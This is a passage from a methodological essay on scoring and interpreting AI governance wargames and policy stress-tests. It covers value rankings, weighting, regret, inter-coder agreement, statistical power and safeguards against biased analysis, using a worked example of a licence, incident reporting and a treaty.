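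Before play, organisers ask each team for a value ranking, which orders what the team most wants to protect or achieve. They do this early because people tend to adjust their aims to fit what happened. A team that set out to spread the benefits of AI but spent the day preventing a war may sincerely remember peace as its goal all along. A written ranking from the morning lets everyone see the change. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance for much the same reason.

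In the worked example, each team ranks three values:

- safety (S): AI causes no mass deaths, and people can still shut it down;
- shared benefit (B): people in poor countries gain from AI as well as people in rich ones;
- rights (R): people keep their privacy, their legal protections and their vote.

The values need definitions because two players can both rank "safety" first while one is thinking of engineered viruses and the other of lost jobs. Players should also write down their own rankings before their team discusses them, or the team may adopt the most senior person's view.

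### Whose values count?

Someone playing a role has two sets of values, their own and the role's. A retired diplomat who plays a Chinese minister may care most about human rights but has to act as the minister would. The role's ranking of values helps explain the player's decisions, but it shouldn't determine whether the measure worked, because the Treaty's score would then depend on what a few players believe Chinese ministers want.

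To score outcomes, organisers need rankings of values from people with a stake in the real decision. These include the ministers who would adopt the measure and the people who would live under it, who rarely attend the exercise. *Stress-testing EU policies* (Andersen, Lunkeit and colleagues, 2022), a study for the European Parliament, recommends always involving people from a variety of groups with different views of the future. For Reporting, organisers could survey hospital patients and employees of small AI companies a few weeks before the exercise. No formula can settle how much each group's ranking should count, so the organisers have to decide this and publish their decision.

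Teams sometimes change their ranking during play, possibly for good reasons. Players who put shared benefit first might reconsider after an AI-designed virus kills thousands of people. The facilitator can accept the new ranking, noting the time and a one-sentence explanation, but should keep the old one too. The organisers then score the run under both rankings. If the same measure comes out ahead both times, the change doesn't affect the choice. Otherwise, readers need to see both results.

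It also helps to ask the players whether they would have chosen the new ranking that morning if someone had described the virus to them. If they would have, they have probably learned something about their values, and the next group could hear the description before ranking anything. If the new ranking merely suits the measure they have defended all day, the old ranking is safer to use.

### Combining rankings that disagree

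Three teams might rank the values like this.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | Safety | Shared benefit | Rights |
| Team 2 | Shared benefit | Rights | Safety |
| Team 3 | Rights | Safety | Shared benefit |

One way to combine the rankings is to add up each value's ranks, with one point for first place, two for second and three for third. The lowest total wins. Safety gets 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. Shared benefit and rights also get 6, so the three values tie.

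The teams can also vote on the values in pairs. Teams 1 and 3 prefer safety to shared benefit, Teams 1 and 2 prefer shared benefit to rights, and Teams 2 and 3 prefer rights to safety. Each value wins one vote and loses another, both by two to one. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each team's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

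A facilitator who doesn't notice the cycle can decide the result by accident, because the value left out of the first vote wins the second. If the teams first choose between safety and shared benefit, safety wins and then loses to rights. If they first choose between shared benefit and rights, shared benefit wins and then loses to safety.

The two methods can also give different results when there is no cycle. Suppose three players rank the values S-B-R and two rank them B-R-S. Safety beats each of the other values by three votes to two, but shared benefit has the lower rank total, 8 against 9 for safety, so it wins on ranks. If the organisers remove rights, which nobody ranked first, the totals become 7 for safety and 8 for shared benefit, and safety wins.

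The organisers often don't need a combined ranking. They can judge the measures separately under each team's ranking and see whether the teams would choose differently. If all three would choose Reporting, their disagreement about values doesn't affect this decision.

### How much safety for how much privacy?

A ranking gives the order of a team's values but not how much of one it would give up for another. This matters when each measure is better on a different value. On a scale from 0 to 10, let Reporting score 5 on safety and 7 on rights, and the Treaty 8 on safety and 3 on rights. If safety has a weight of *w* and rights has the remaining 1 − *w*, the totals are:

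- Reporting: 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 2*w*
- Treaty: 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*

The totals are equal when *w* is 4/7, or about 57%. The Treaty scores higher above that weight, and Reporting scores higher below it. Two ministers who both rank safety first could therefore choose differently if one uses a weight of 55% and the other 60%.

It is hard to say what a weight of 55% means, and asking people how important safety is doesn't produce a usable answer. A British government guide from 2024, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, illustrates the problem with a family choosing a car. Safety is very important to them, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should have little weight in the choice. The guide recommends swing weighting, which takes account of how much the options differ:

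1. For each criterion, give the best option 100 and the worst 0, and place the others between them.
2. Ask which swing from worst to best matters most, and give that criterion a weight of 100.
3. Compare every other swing with that one. A swing that matters half as much gets 50.
4. Convert the weights to percentages, multiply them by the scores and add up the results.
5. Change any disputed weights and scores to see whether the winner changes.

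For Reporting and the Treaty, the participants would compare a gain of three points on safety with a gain of four points on rights. After step 1, the Treaty scores 100 on safety and 0 on rights, and Reporting scores the reverse, so the choice now changes at a safety weight of 50%. The minister who gave safety 55% would choose Reporting on the original scale and the Treaty on the new one. People therefore need to know which scale a weight belongs to before they can interpret it.

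In the guide's own example, changing the weights changes which option wins. Option A leads Option C by 85 to 78.5 when the four criteria are weighted 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. With weights of 20%, 60%, 10% and 10%, C leads by 83 to 82.5. An earlier table in the guide gives C a score of 40 on the first criterion instead of 80, which is probably a slip. With 40, A would win under both sets of weights, so one wrong score can affect the result as much as a real disagreement about values.

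The British Treasury's manual for appraising policies, *The Green Book 2026*, allows swing weighting only for narrowing a long list of options, with an expert facilitator. It recommends against simple "weighting and scoring", which it describes as less transparent and lacking an objective basis. Once the list is short, officials compare the remaining options by estimating their costs and benefits. Nobody can yet estimate the benefits of AI measures with much confidence, so an exercise belongs at the earlier stage, when officials are narrowing the list.

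Weighted totals also assume that good performance on one value can make up for poor performance on another. This is unreasonable in extreme cases, since shared benefits can't compensate people whom an AI system has killed. Poudyal refused to average scores in the university study for a similar reason. The organisers can set a minimum for safety and reject any measure that falls below it before they apply weights. In the equivalent step in the Treasury's manual, officials give a red rating to any choice that fails an essential requirement and drop it.

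### A player can win while the measure fails

Players need aims of their own, and designers often write these as victory conditions. In Intelligence Rising, for example, a team wins by gaining a lead over the others. But a player's win doesn't show whether a governance measure worked. If a company secretly trains a model abroad and takes over the market, its player wins even though the Licence has failed. The Licence succeeds if the regulator catches the company in time, though the player may then lose.

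Mixing the players' scores with the score for the measure being tested would spoil the test. If the designer gave every player points for preventing accidents, players would have little reason to evade the Licence, and it would seem to work better than it does. In the Polish bus game, price-fixing was good for the operators but counted against the draft law.

Victory conditions still affect the measure's score indirectly. If only the first state to build AGI can win, both states will probably race, and the Treaty may collapse because of that rule. A state might more realistically aim to avoid falling more than a year behind its rival, which a verified pause could satisfy. A company might aim to stay solvent and keep its largest customers. An observer can't easily tell whether a treaty collapsed because it was weak or because the players' aims were unrealistic, so people who have worked in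 such organisations should check the aims before play.

### Wind-tunnelling

The simplest way to record how several measures perform in several futures is a wind-tunnelling table, named after the tunnels in which engineers test aircraft. Each row is a measure and each column is a future. A British government template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), allows three entries: "Robust", "Modify" and "Will not work". For the worked example, the organisers might fill in the table as follows after their runs.

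| | Slow | Race | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Robust | Modify: the regulator approves whatever its own government's project needs | Will not work: dangerous training falls below the threshold |
| Reporting | Robust | Robust | Modify: shutdown orders come too late, but warnings help other hospitals |
| Treaty | Robust | Robust | Will not work: inspectors can't check thousands of ordinary servers |

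The entry for Reporting in Spread reflects the red team's work. The organisers saw that shutdown orders would probably come too late, so they added early warning to the criterion before play began.

The Environment Agency's *Future of environmental monitoring* (2024) describes a session of this kind held in England. The agency had already written statements of what it wanted from future monitoring, such as real-time data from networked sensors. In two hours, 21 officials tested the statements against four scenarios about wireless technology. They split into four groups, each taking two statements and two scenarios. For each pairing, the group listed what would help or hinder the statement and which events might force a change, then marked the pairing green, yellow or red. The agency used the results to decide which statements to implement first and which to rewrite.

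That is a lot of planning for two hours' work, but there is little evidence behind each cell. Unless the groups' assignments overlapped, each colour represents the opinion of about five people. The officials also only imagined how a statement would fare, with no opponent trying to defeat it. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists confirmation bias as a limitation of wind-tunnelling, since people who like a policy tend to find that it works. Another British worksheet, *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), has facilitators clarify the policy's objectives before the test and remind groups not to change a scenario to make a policy work better.

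The worksheet suggests one group for each scenario. This saves time, but if the group in Spread is strict, every measure will look worse there. A second group could repeat a few cells to check. The worksheet and the Environment Agency also use "redundant" where the template has "Will not work", but the two can mean different things. A cap on training is redundant if all development has already stopped, but it doesn't work if developers can hide from inspectors. Drafters need to know which has happened, so the table should have a separate entry for each.

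### One set of scores, two winners

Numbers make it possible to compare whole rows. In the worked example, judges give each measure a score from 0 to 10 in each future, with 5 as the lowest score they would accept.

| | Slow | Race | Spread | Average | Largest regret | Futures with 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Reporting | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 | 3 | 3 |
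| Treaty | 8 | 9 | 1 | 6.00 | 4 | 2 |

The Treaty has the highest average score, but Reporting is the better choice for anyone who wants to limit the largest regret. Regret is the gap between a measure's score and the best score in the same future. Reporting scores 2 points below the Treaty's 8 in Slow and 3 points below its 9 in Race, and it has the best score in Spread, so its largest regret is 3. The Treaty has no regret in Slow or Race but a regret of 4 in Spread, and the Licence has a regret of 4 in Race. Reporting also suits anyone who wants an acceptable result everywhere, because only Reporting reaches 5 in all three futures.

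An average treats the futures as equally likely, even if the organisers did not intend this. If they count Spread twice, perhaps because they have written two versions of it, Reporting averages 5.5 and the Treaty 4.75. The largest regrets stay the same, because a second copy of a future adds no new gap. If Slow and Race are equally likely, the Treaty has the better average as long as the chance of Spread is below 5/13, or about 38%. A minister may find it easier to judge whether the chance is above or below 38% than to name an exact probability.

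Regret has a different weakness because it depends on which measures are in the table. Suppose a fourth measure scored 10 in Slow and 0 in the other two futures. Hardly anyone would choose it, but adding it would raise Reporting's regret in Slow from 2 to 4. The first three measures would then all have a largest regret of 4, and Reporting would lose its advantage. Somebody who wanted the Treaty to win could try adding a measure like this, so the organisers should fix the list before they see any scores.

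The threshold rule's result depends on where the organisers set the threshold. Reporting scores exactly the minimum in Spread. If slightly stricter judges there took a point off every measure, no measure would be acceptable in all three futures, although the averages would keep their order and the regrets wouldn't change.

The table also needs a row for the baseline. If Spread scores 1 with no measure in force, the Treaty has made no difference there. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre includes this comparison in *Stress-testing of policy options using foresight scenarios*. It tested five policy options and a baseline against scenarios for the EU's place in the world in 2040. The options were for a proposal on patents that companies need to follow technical standards.

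### What does an 8 mean?

The Treaty's average depends on the size of the gaps between scores, as well as their order. Judges can often agree that the Treaty did better in Race than in Slow, and that it did better in Slow than the Licence did. This gives an ordinal scale, on which only the order has meaning. If that is all the judges know, they could write 7.2 instead of 8 and 8.2 instead of 9. The order would stay the same, since 7.2 is still above the Licence's 7, but the Treaty's average would fall to 5.47, below Reporting's 5.67.

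Nothing in the runs has changed, so the Treaty's lead must depend on the size of the gaps between the scores. An average makes sense only if the step from 5 to 6 is worth as much as the step from 8 to 9. Regret needs the same assumption because it subtracts one score from another. Reporting still has the smallest regret after the relabelling above, but another relabelling can reverse that result too. If the judges write 3 instead of 5, the order stays the same and Reporting's largest regret is still 3, but the Treaty's falls to 2.

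The threshold rule is safer in this respect. If the threshold moves with the label, Reporting passes in all three futures under either relabelling. The judges need to agree only on which outcomes are acceptable. However, the rule ignores how well a measure does above the threshold, so the Treaty's excellent result in Race counts no more than a bare pass.

Organisers who want to average scores can make the gaps between them more meaningful by describing the points on the scale before play. For safety, 0 might mean more than a million deaths, 5 a serious incident that the authorities contain, and 10 no serious incident. Organisers can then ask the judges whether they would accept a fall from 10 to 8 in one future in exchange for a rise from 4 to 6 in another that is equally likely. If the judges refuse, the scale needs more work before its scores can be averaged.

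### Robust decision making

RAND researchers, including Lempert, developed robust decision making for problems in which people can't agree on probabilities. Analysts and decision makers first list the uncertain conditions, the available actions, the relationships that connect actions to results, and the results that matter. They then test each action in many futures and use scenario discovery to find the conditions in which a promising action fails. They change that action and test it again. They consider how likely the bad futures are only at the end, when they know which probabilities would affect the choice. The 38% figure for Spread is a small example.

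This process differs from a scoring table mainly in that it continues after someone finds the highest score. The Treaty does very well in two futures but fails in the third, so the drafters could improve it or add a hedge. They might combine it with Reporting and choose a signpost, such as the amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model. If that amount fell below a set level, money would move from inspecting data centres to warning hospitals.

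This combination needs runs of its own and shouldn't simply be given the best score in each future (8, 9 and 5). Companies might report fewer incidents if they thought foreign inspectors would read the reports, and the combination could then do worse in Spread than Reporting alone.

Three futures are far too few for the full method, which usually needs a computer model and thousands of cases. An exercise can still reveal something the model leaves out. For example, if players keep finding the same way to hide a data centre, the modellers can add it to the model's relationships and see how much it matters across the other cases.

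### Counting and timing

Some results need less judgement because an observer can count or time them. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes an early-warning system for AI that companies use internally, based on the rules that regulators wrote for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Researchers and companies would report dangerous capabilities or security failures to a government coordinator, who would pass each report to a group of specialists. Mehta wants to test the system in exercises about, for example, an insider who tries to steal a company's AI agent. The exercises would measure:

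- time to triage, which is how long the coordinator takes to judge a report's severity and send it to the right group;
- mitigation uptake, or how widely organisations apply the recommended fix;
- compromise dwell time, which is how long an intruder or a faulty system stays in place before somebody removes it;
- disclosure quality, meaning how good the information in the reports is.

Some groups would respond under the new system and others under existing arrangements. Mehta hasn't run these exercises yet, but the plan includes both a baseline and indicators fixed in advance, which many AI exercises lack.

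The four measures would not be equally trustworthy in a game. To measure time to triage, organisers could give a team 40 reports and time how long it takes to find the five that describe a dangerous system. This would measure the players' actual performance. Dwell time is more doubtful if a facilitator decides that the intruder stayed for nine days, because that number is a judgement about how well the defenders would have done, even though it looks just as precise. Disclosure quality also needs a judge, but the judge could use a checklist of facts that each report should contain.

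Players can also improve an indicator without improving the outcome. A team could cut its triage time to seconds by marking every report as urgent, so the organisers need to count wrong classifications too. Mehta expects companies to manipulate the figures in the proposed system, as banks have done by choosing favourable assumptions when calculating how risky their assets are. Bank regulators responded by requiring a bank's own figure to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta suggests publishing both a company's own risk figure and a standard one, so outsiders can see the gap. Exercise organisers could similarly publish the drafters' scores for their own measure beside those of independent judges.

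### Are the numbers worth having?

People who defend using numbers argue that numbers make vague claims easier to check. An article in the British magazine Prospect points out that Treasury appraisals force a project's supporters to write down and justify its likely cost and number of users. Without an appraisal, supporters may list the project's benefits as if the money had no other use. Scores have a similar advantage in an exercise. Two observers might both write that Reporting "worked fairly well" in Spread and discover that they disagree only when one gives it a 7 and the other a 3.

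The case against numbers is that readers forget where they came from. Mehta raises this objection to the early-warning system, which combines several estimates into measures of risk. One of them counts the hours experts have spent attacking a model, and an hour with full access to the model's inner workings counts five times as much as an hour with only the public interface. Mehta calls these weights placeholders. A critic could say the system would borrow "the appearance of rigour" from banking without the conditions that make banking ratios work. Mehta replies that pilot exercises would calibrate the measures and could prove them wrong. This is a fair answer as long as nobody uses the figures for real decisions before the pilots.

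A written analysis can find serious faults in a proposed law without scoring outcomes. Andersen and colleagues tested the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which differs from the law the EU later adopted, against an imagined cyberattack that destroyed data across Europe. They went through the articles and asked what each would require after the attack. Much of the draft relied on companies keeping logs and records of high-risk AI systems, but it had no provision for losing all those records at once. One possible repair, which a score would not have suggested, was to store copies offline, though they wanted an estimate of the cost first.

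They also found a conflict that wouldn't show up in a single score. After such an attack, governments might want to use AI surveillance to find the culprits. The draft's safeguards could delay this but would also protect people's rights. A score of 5 out of 10 for this part of the scenario might mean that the draft did moderately well on both speed and rights, or very well on one and badly on the other.

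In the worked example, the Treaty's scores add up to 18 and Reporting's to 17. If Reporting had scored one point more in any one future, the two would tie, so presenting averages of 6.00 and 5.67 as a clear win would be misleading. The organisers should state how small the lead is and which changes in scores would reverse it. A Treasury announcement, *New Green Book to ensure that investment in all parts of the UK given a fair hearing*, similarly says that officials should not treat the ratio of benefits to costs as a pass mark and that ministers should see more than "one headline number".

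The Treasury's manual also requires a short paragraph of evidence and assumptions beside every red, amber or green rating. An exercise report could do the same for each cell of its table, and give each judge's score as well as the average. For Reporting in Spread, the paragraph might explain that warnings reached most hospitals within two days but never reached small clinics. A drafter would then know which part of the measure to change, and a critic could ask who decided that the warnings would arrive so quickly.

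## What can be concluded when the results are words?

An exercise mostly produces talk. Organisers can time how long a team takes to sort its reports, but nearly everything else reaches the reader through people who listened to the players and summarised what they heard. These listeners can introduce errors at every step, even if the players were excellent and the scenario was realistic.

### From speech to finding

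Suppose the organisers of the worked example want to know whether the Treaty gives states in Race a reason to train models in secret. Two hours of discussion comes to about 18,000 words, and four teams in separate rooms would produce four times as much. The organisers can record and transcribe all of it, or have notetakers write down whatever seems important. Notes are cheaper, and officials may speak more freely without a recorder in the room. But notetakers interpret as they write. If a minister says her country will stay in the Treaty "as long as they do", one notetaker might write "supports the Treaty" and another "expects to leave".

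Analysts then need a coding scheme, which is a list of categories with a rule for applying each one. A remark might count as an "evasion proposal" if a player suggests a way for their own side to train above the cap without the inspectors finding out. The rule should also settle awkward cases in advance. A joke might count only if a teammate takes it up, and accusing the other side of cheating might not count.

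Two coders apply the scheme separately, without discussing it. Here is an invented result for 40 statements.

| | Coder B marks it | Coder B leaves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A marks it | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Coder A leaves it | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 40 |

The coders agree on 30 of the 40 statements, or 75%. Some of that agreement could be luck, because each of them marks 62.5% of the statements. If they did so at random, both would mark a statement 39% of the time (0.625 × 0.625) and both would leave it 14% of the time (0.375 × 0.375), so they would agree on about 53%. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

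kappa = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.47 is "moderate". Claiming that the Treaty caused a small rise in evasion proposals would be unwise when the coders disagree on a quarter of the statements.

Raw agreement is especially misleading for rare events, which are often the ones a drafter cares about most. Suppose two coders review 40 statements. Both mark the same one, each marks two more that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 35. They agree on 90% of the statements, but kappa is only 0.28.

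The coders can then discuss the disputed statements, make the coding rule more precise and try it on new material, because coding the same 40 statements again would mostly test whether they remember the discussion. Even a high kappa shows only that the two coders read the words the same way, and both might mistake a bluff for a real plan.

When comparing runs, analysts should usually count runs rather than statements, since one talkative player could make half of the evasion proposals. Counting players can also be misleading. Fifty people took part in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, but they sat in four groups and influenced one another, so for most purposes the exercise provides four observations.

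### The two main AI series as data

RAND's analysts work from notes on the needs that players state and those that the discussion seems to imply. In their report on Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues don't describe a coding scheme or say how often the analysts agreed.

This makes it hard to separate a player's request from an analyst's inference. Players asked, for example, which machines and control systems they could shut down without shutting down all of them. Smith and colleagues inferred that the government needs to know which of these systems are in use across the country. That seems right, but another analyst might have concluded that the companies running them need their own emergency plans. The report is easier to check where it gives how many exercises a point came up in. Elsewhere it refers to "many participants", which could mean six people or thirty. RAND also made small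 changes to the scenario between runs, which makes checking harder.

The series shows that experienced people can face a crisis in which their preferred responses are incompatible, and it records their reasons. It also gives researchers a list of capabilities to investigate. It can't show how often real officials would react in the same way.

The evidence from Intelligence Rising is more indirect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied on three facilitators, who had led 20, 19 and 15 of the 43 games, some of them jointly. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states. They did so for 17 games (40%). They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. For many of the other games, the evidence is largely what the facilitators remembered, in some cases almost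 four years later.

Alexander Saeri, a co-author who was not a facilitator, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. The three facilitators separately listed answers to three research questions, then met to group the answers into clusters and agree on labels. Making separate lists was a good precaution, because each person could remember things before hearing the others. But the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, and nobody else checked the clusters. The same three people also helped design the game, ruled on the players' actions, recalled what happened and co-wrote the paper. They acknowledge this and warn that facilitators push the story in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to.

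These problems affect some findings more than others. The finding that no team took the offer to delay a finished system for safety reasons needs little interpretation, and a facilitator would probably remember an exception. The finding that governments were slow to make policy depends much more on judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as slow. Publishing the theme rankings from the 17 documented games would let readers compare the facilitators' overall impressions with what they wrote after individual games.

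### Can it happen, and how often?

Different claims need different amounts of evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A failure can occur | A state can hide a data centre from the Treaty's inspectors in a steelworks | One run, and a check outside the game that each step is possible |
| A failure is common | Most states would try to hide one | Many independent runs, with players who resemble the real decision-makers |
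| A measure changes the result | The Treaty reduces secret training | Runs with and without the Treaty that are otherwise alike |

Exercises are best at finding failures that can occur. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency had expected federal help to arrive automatically in a disaster and learned that it had to make a formal request. One run was enough to show the problem, because anyone could look up the rule afterwards. If a state hides a data centre in a game, that result needs more checking, because the umpire may have let it hide something that would be obvious from its electricity use.

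It takes far more runs to show that a failure is rare. Suppose four groups play the Treaty in Race and none abandons it. If half of all such groups would abandon it, four in a row would still keep it about 6% of the time, so four runs can't rule out a rate of one half. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. For *n* independent runs without the event, it is:

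upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an outcome never occurs in 4 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate is 53%. The bound falls to 11% with 26 runs, the number of games in each of RAND's two largest combined reports. For the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, it is about 7%, so players might sometimes agree to delay a finished system even though the facilitators never saw it happen.

The same reasoning applies when every group does something. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to China, but that result is compatible with a true share as low as 47%. Only one group pointed out that the rogue agents had probably compromised ordinary communications, and the 95% range for that share is about 1% to 81%. Calling the back channel a consensus and leaving out the communications problem would be reading too much into four sessions.

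### How many runs would a fair test need?

Showing that a measure changes the result requires comparing runs with and without it, which takes even more runs. Suppose a dangerous system stops in time in 50% of runs without Reporting and 75% with it, which would be a large benefit for any regulation. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, organisers need about 58 runs with the measure and 58 without, or 116 runs for one measure in one future. Testing three measures and a baseline in each of three futures would take 696 runs.

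Bigger effects take far fewer runs to detect. About 15 runs in each arm would be enough to detect a rise from 25% to 75%. With four in each, the result would be convincing only if every run in the Reporting arm succeeded and every run in the other arm failed. If Reporting made no difference and exactly four of the eight runs succeeded, all four successes would fall in the Reporting arm once in 70 times. Measuring how many hours the system kept running, instead of only whether it stopped in time, would usually reduce the number of runs needed too, as long as the hours aren't an umpire's guess.

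The worked example has twelve planned runs, one for each combination. These are enough to find ways the measures could fail and to identify comparisons that deserve more work, but not to show that Reporting succeeds more often than the Treaty. RAND has run hundreds of two-hour exercises, which suggests that a large organisation could manage 116 runs, but it would have to keep the scenario the same throughout. Some organisers are already looking at language models as a way to get more runs.

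### Why real runs are worth less than independent ones

These calculations assume that each run is independent, like a separate toss of a coin. Real runs share players, facilitators and scripts.

RAND widened its list of officials for Robot Insurgency partly through recommendations from people it had already invited and from its own AI policy experts. Groups found Intelligence Rising by word of mouth, mostly through circles already interested in AI strategy and risk. These are practical ways to find knowledgeable participants, but the participants are likely to have read the same papers and worked with each other, so a second group may repeat the first group's views without adding much evidence.

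Rubel describes a military organisation that gave a result more weight each time it appeared in another game. The organisation mainly recorded the comments of senior experts. The same people kept being invited, so an expert with a favourite theory could make it look better supported just by attending more games.

Facilitators create a similar problem. If runs come in batches of *m* with the same facilitator, and the correlation between results in a batch is *r*, then *n* runs contain roughly as much information as this many independent ones:

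*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Suppose two facilitators lead 13 runs each, and the correlation between runs led by the same facilitator is 0.2. The 26 runs then provide about as much information as 7.6 independent runs (26/3.4). For an outcome that did not occur in any run, the upper bound on its probability rises from 11% to about 32%.

More runs don't correct an error that every run shares. If the script for Race has inspectors take a month to enter a site, a thousand groups will find that inspections are slow. Counting the same event across different games can also mislead if the organisers caused it for different reasons. Rubel gives the example of two games in which several ships of a new type sink. In one of them, the umpires sank the ships deliberately to see how headquarters would handle the reports, so those losses aren't evidence that the ships are vulnerable.

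Some outcomes are also missing because nobody could imagine them. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) doubt that designers of a game about the Iraq war would have included anything like the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which badly damaged America's reputation in the Arab world. They argue that even a hostile red team is limited by its own view of the world. If no regulator ever takes a bribe in a set of AI exercises, that may therefore reflect the players' politeness more than the honesty of regulators.

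### What kind of knowledge is this?

Professional wargamers disagree about what their results are worth. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, thinks games produce "indicative" knowledge. They can suggest possible events and causal links, but someone still has to judge whether those links hold in reality. He recommends treating a game as a kind of artificial history and tracing each result back to the players' decisions and umpires' rulings that produced it, instead of counting how often it happened.

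What analysts can conclude from a game's final result depends on whether fixed rules or umpires determined it. If fixed rules did, and they model reality well, analysts can learn from who won. Umpires who aren't bound by fixed rules sometimes decide what situation the sponsor needs next and then invent events that lead to it. Rubel thinks such a game can still expose defects in a plan, but it can't show which side would win.

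Rubel saw this danger at a large annual naval game in 2000. A small group of experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made quick and aggressive decisions. The commanders struck first and won decisively. The organisers concluded that computer networks had proved valuable by speeding up command, but Rubel thought this conclusion was invalid because the leadership had been unrealistic.

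Rubel also argues that an event isn't a wargame if its only data are what participants said. By that standard, RAND's Day After exercises are discussions. Perla and McGrady use a broader definition that includes seminar-style sessions. Rubel's distinction is more useful for testing a measure, because a test needs decisions that have consequences.

Downes-Martin (2011), in *Adjudication*, a talk by another professor at the Naval War College, is more sceptical about the umpires. In a traditional battle game, they can rely on physics and on records of many earlier fights. Nobody has such records for a new kind of crisis, such as his example of an information war during a regional nuclear conflict. The umpires then have to decide what could happen, what does happen and what each team learns about it, although they know no more about the subject than the players. He concludes that the umpires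 are the most powerful players in the game and that analysts should study their decisions as they do the other players'. His description fits games about AGI at least as well as it fits his own example.

He doesn't trust the players' decisions either, because research suggests people are poor at predicting what they would do with different information. He proposes studying their beliefs instead, since beliefs tend to survive contrary evidence. A nuclear game in 2009 used part of this approach by comparing the message each side meant to send with the one its opponent received. In a Treaty run, State A might invite inspectors early to show good faith, while State B assumes State A has already moved the chips. A record of that misunderstanding would help a drafter even if neither team's next move was realistic.

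But Downes-Martin presents it as a hypothesis that beliefs in a game predict beliefs in real life, and his talk includes no test of it. Ignoring decisions would also remove much of the point of testing a rule, because a loophole that a player finds in the Licence exists whether or not that player would use it in real life.

Perla and McGrady think games work mainly by changing the people who play them. A novel can make readers feel that its events are real, but players also have to act on those events and take responsibility for the consequences. This gives them something closer to experience, which may help them in a later crisis even if its details differ from the game's.

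If this is right, it is a good reason to hold exercises, but also a reason to distrust how convinced people feel afterwards. Perla and McGrady give the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which assumed that each case would infect ten other people, a number they consider far too high. The former senator Sam Nunn, who played the president, later told Congress about the "shock, stress, and horror" his team had felt. A more accurate number might have made the exercise less frightening, so the players' strong reaction was not evidence that the scenario was right.

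Other researchers want to run games more like experiments. Andrew Reddie and colleagues argued in 2018 that online games could provide many more players and let researchers change one condition at a time. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends games to political scientists for studying rare events, using new games or the records of old ones. It emphasises ecological validity, or how closely a study's conditions resemble the real situation. A group arguing over a crisis is closer to a cabinet meeting than a person answering a survey alone is.

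Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, complain that "guild-like communities" of wargamers have often resisted advances in social science. Rubel had called for a guild fifteen years earlier, but wanted it to have common standards and a refereed journal. He also accepted that simple games, repeated many times, can produce valid statistics, so the two sides are closer than they may seem.

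The main difficulty with experiments is that a game simple enough to repeat 116 times may leave out what matters. An online player who clicks "comply" or "cheat" will never think of the steelworks. For an AI measure, it seems sensible to run a few rich games first to look for ways it can fail, then build a short, fixed game around the most worrying failure. Drafters can repair an obvious loophole without waiting for statistics, but showing that the repaired measure works better than no measure requires comparing the two in repeated games.

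### Making the results easier to check

Downes-Martin lists three conditions present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers think they already know the answer, their careers are under pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce their results exactly. He thinks all three are likely in important wargames. In *Your boss, players and sponsor* (Downes-Martin, 2012), he adds that senior people in each of those groups have the power to damage a game's quality. They can do so without being dishonest, since a sponsor who has spent two years drafting the Treaty may sincerely believe that a run with a bad result was badly played.

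Registering the plan beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The organisers can give someone outside the project their criterion for success, the coding scheme, the planned number of runs and the reasons they would exclude a run. Fixing the number of runs matters because organisers who stop as soon as the results look good will often find a benefit that isn't there. They can still report unexpected findings, but they should say that they weren't looking for them.

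The comparison arm should get the same briefing, facilitators and playing time as the arm with the measure. Organisers can toss a coin to decide which groups play with the Treaty. Otherwise, they may give it to the most experienced officials to get their comments on the text, and those officials might handle the crisis better even without it.

In blind coding, the coders don't know which arm a transcript comes from. This is only partly possible with a Treaty, because removing every mention of inspectors would leave very little text. The organisers can still shuffle the transcripts, hide the dates and choose coders who have no stake in the result. To judge the outcome, they can ask someone to write half a page about how each run ended, including who had trained which models and what harm followed, without mentioning the Treaty, and show the judges only that summary.

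Independent analysis helps for similar reasons. Rubel doubts that sponsors will reliably notice unwelcome results, and points out that contractors have a reason not to press such findings because they hope for more work. He recommends using analysts whose employers can't punish them for bad news, and wants the head of the sponsoring organisation to hear the results directly instead of through staff who might soften them.

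Finally, organisers can publish the transcripts with names removed, along with the coding scheme, every version of the scenario and a log of the umpires' rulings. The Hoover Institution plans an open archive of wargames, which could make it more common for outsiders to check results. Even with names removed, a reader could often guess who played the treasury secretary, and serving officials may refuse to take part if they expect their words to be published. In that case, the organisers could let a few outside researchers read the transcripts in confidence. Anyone with access to the transcripts who doubts that the minister supported the Treaty could check what she said after "as long as they do".

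## Can language models supply the missing runs?

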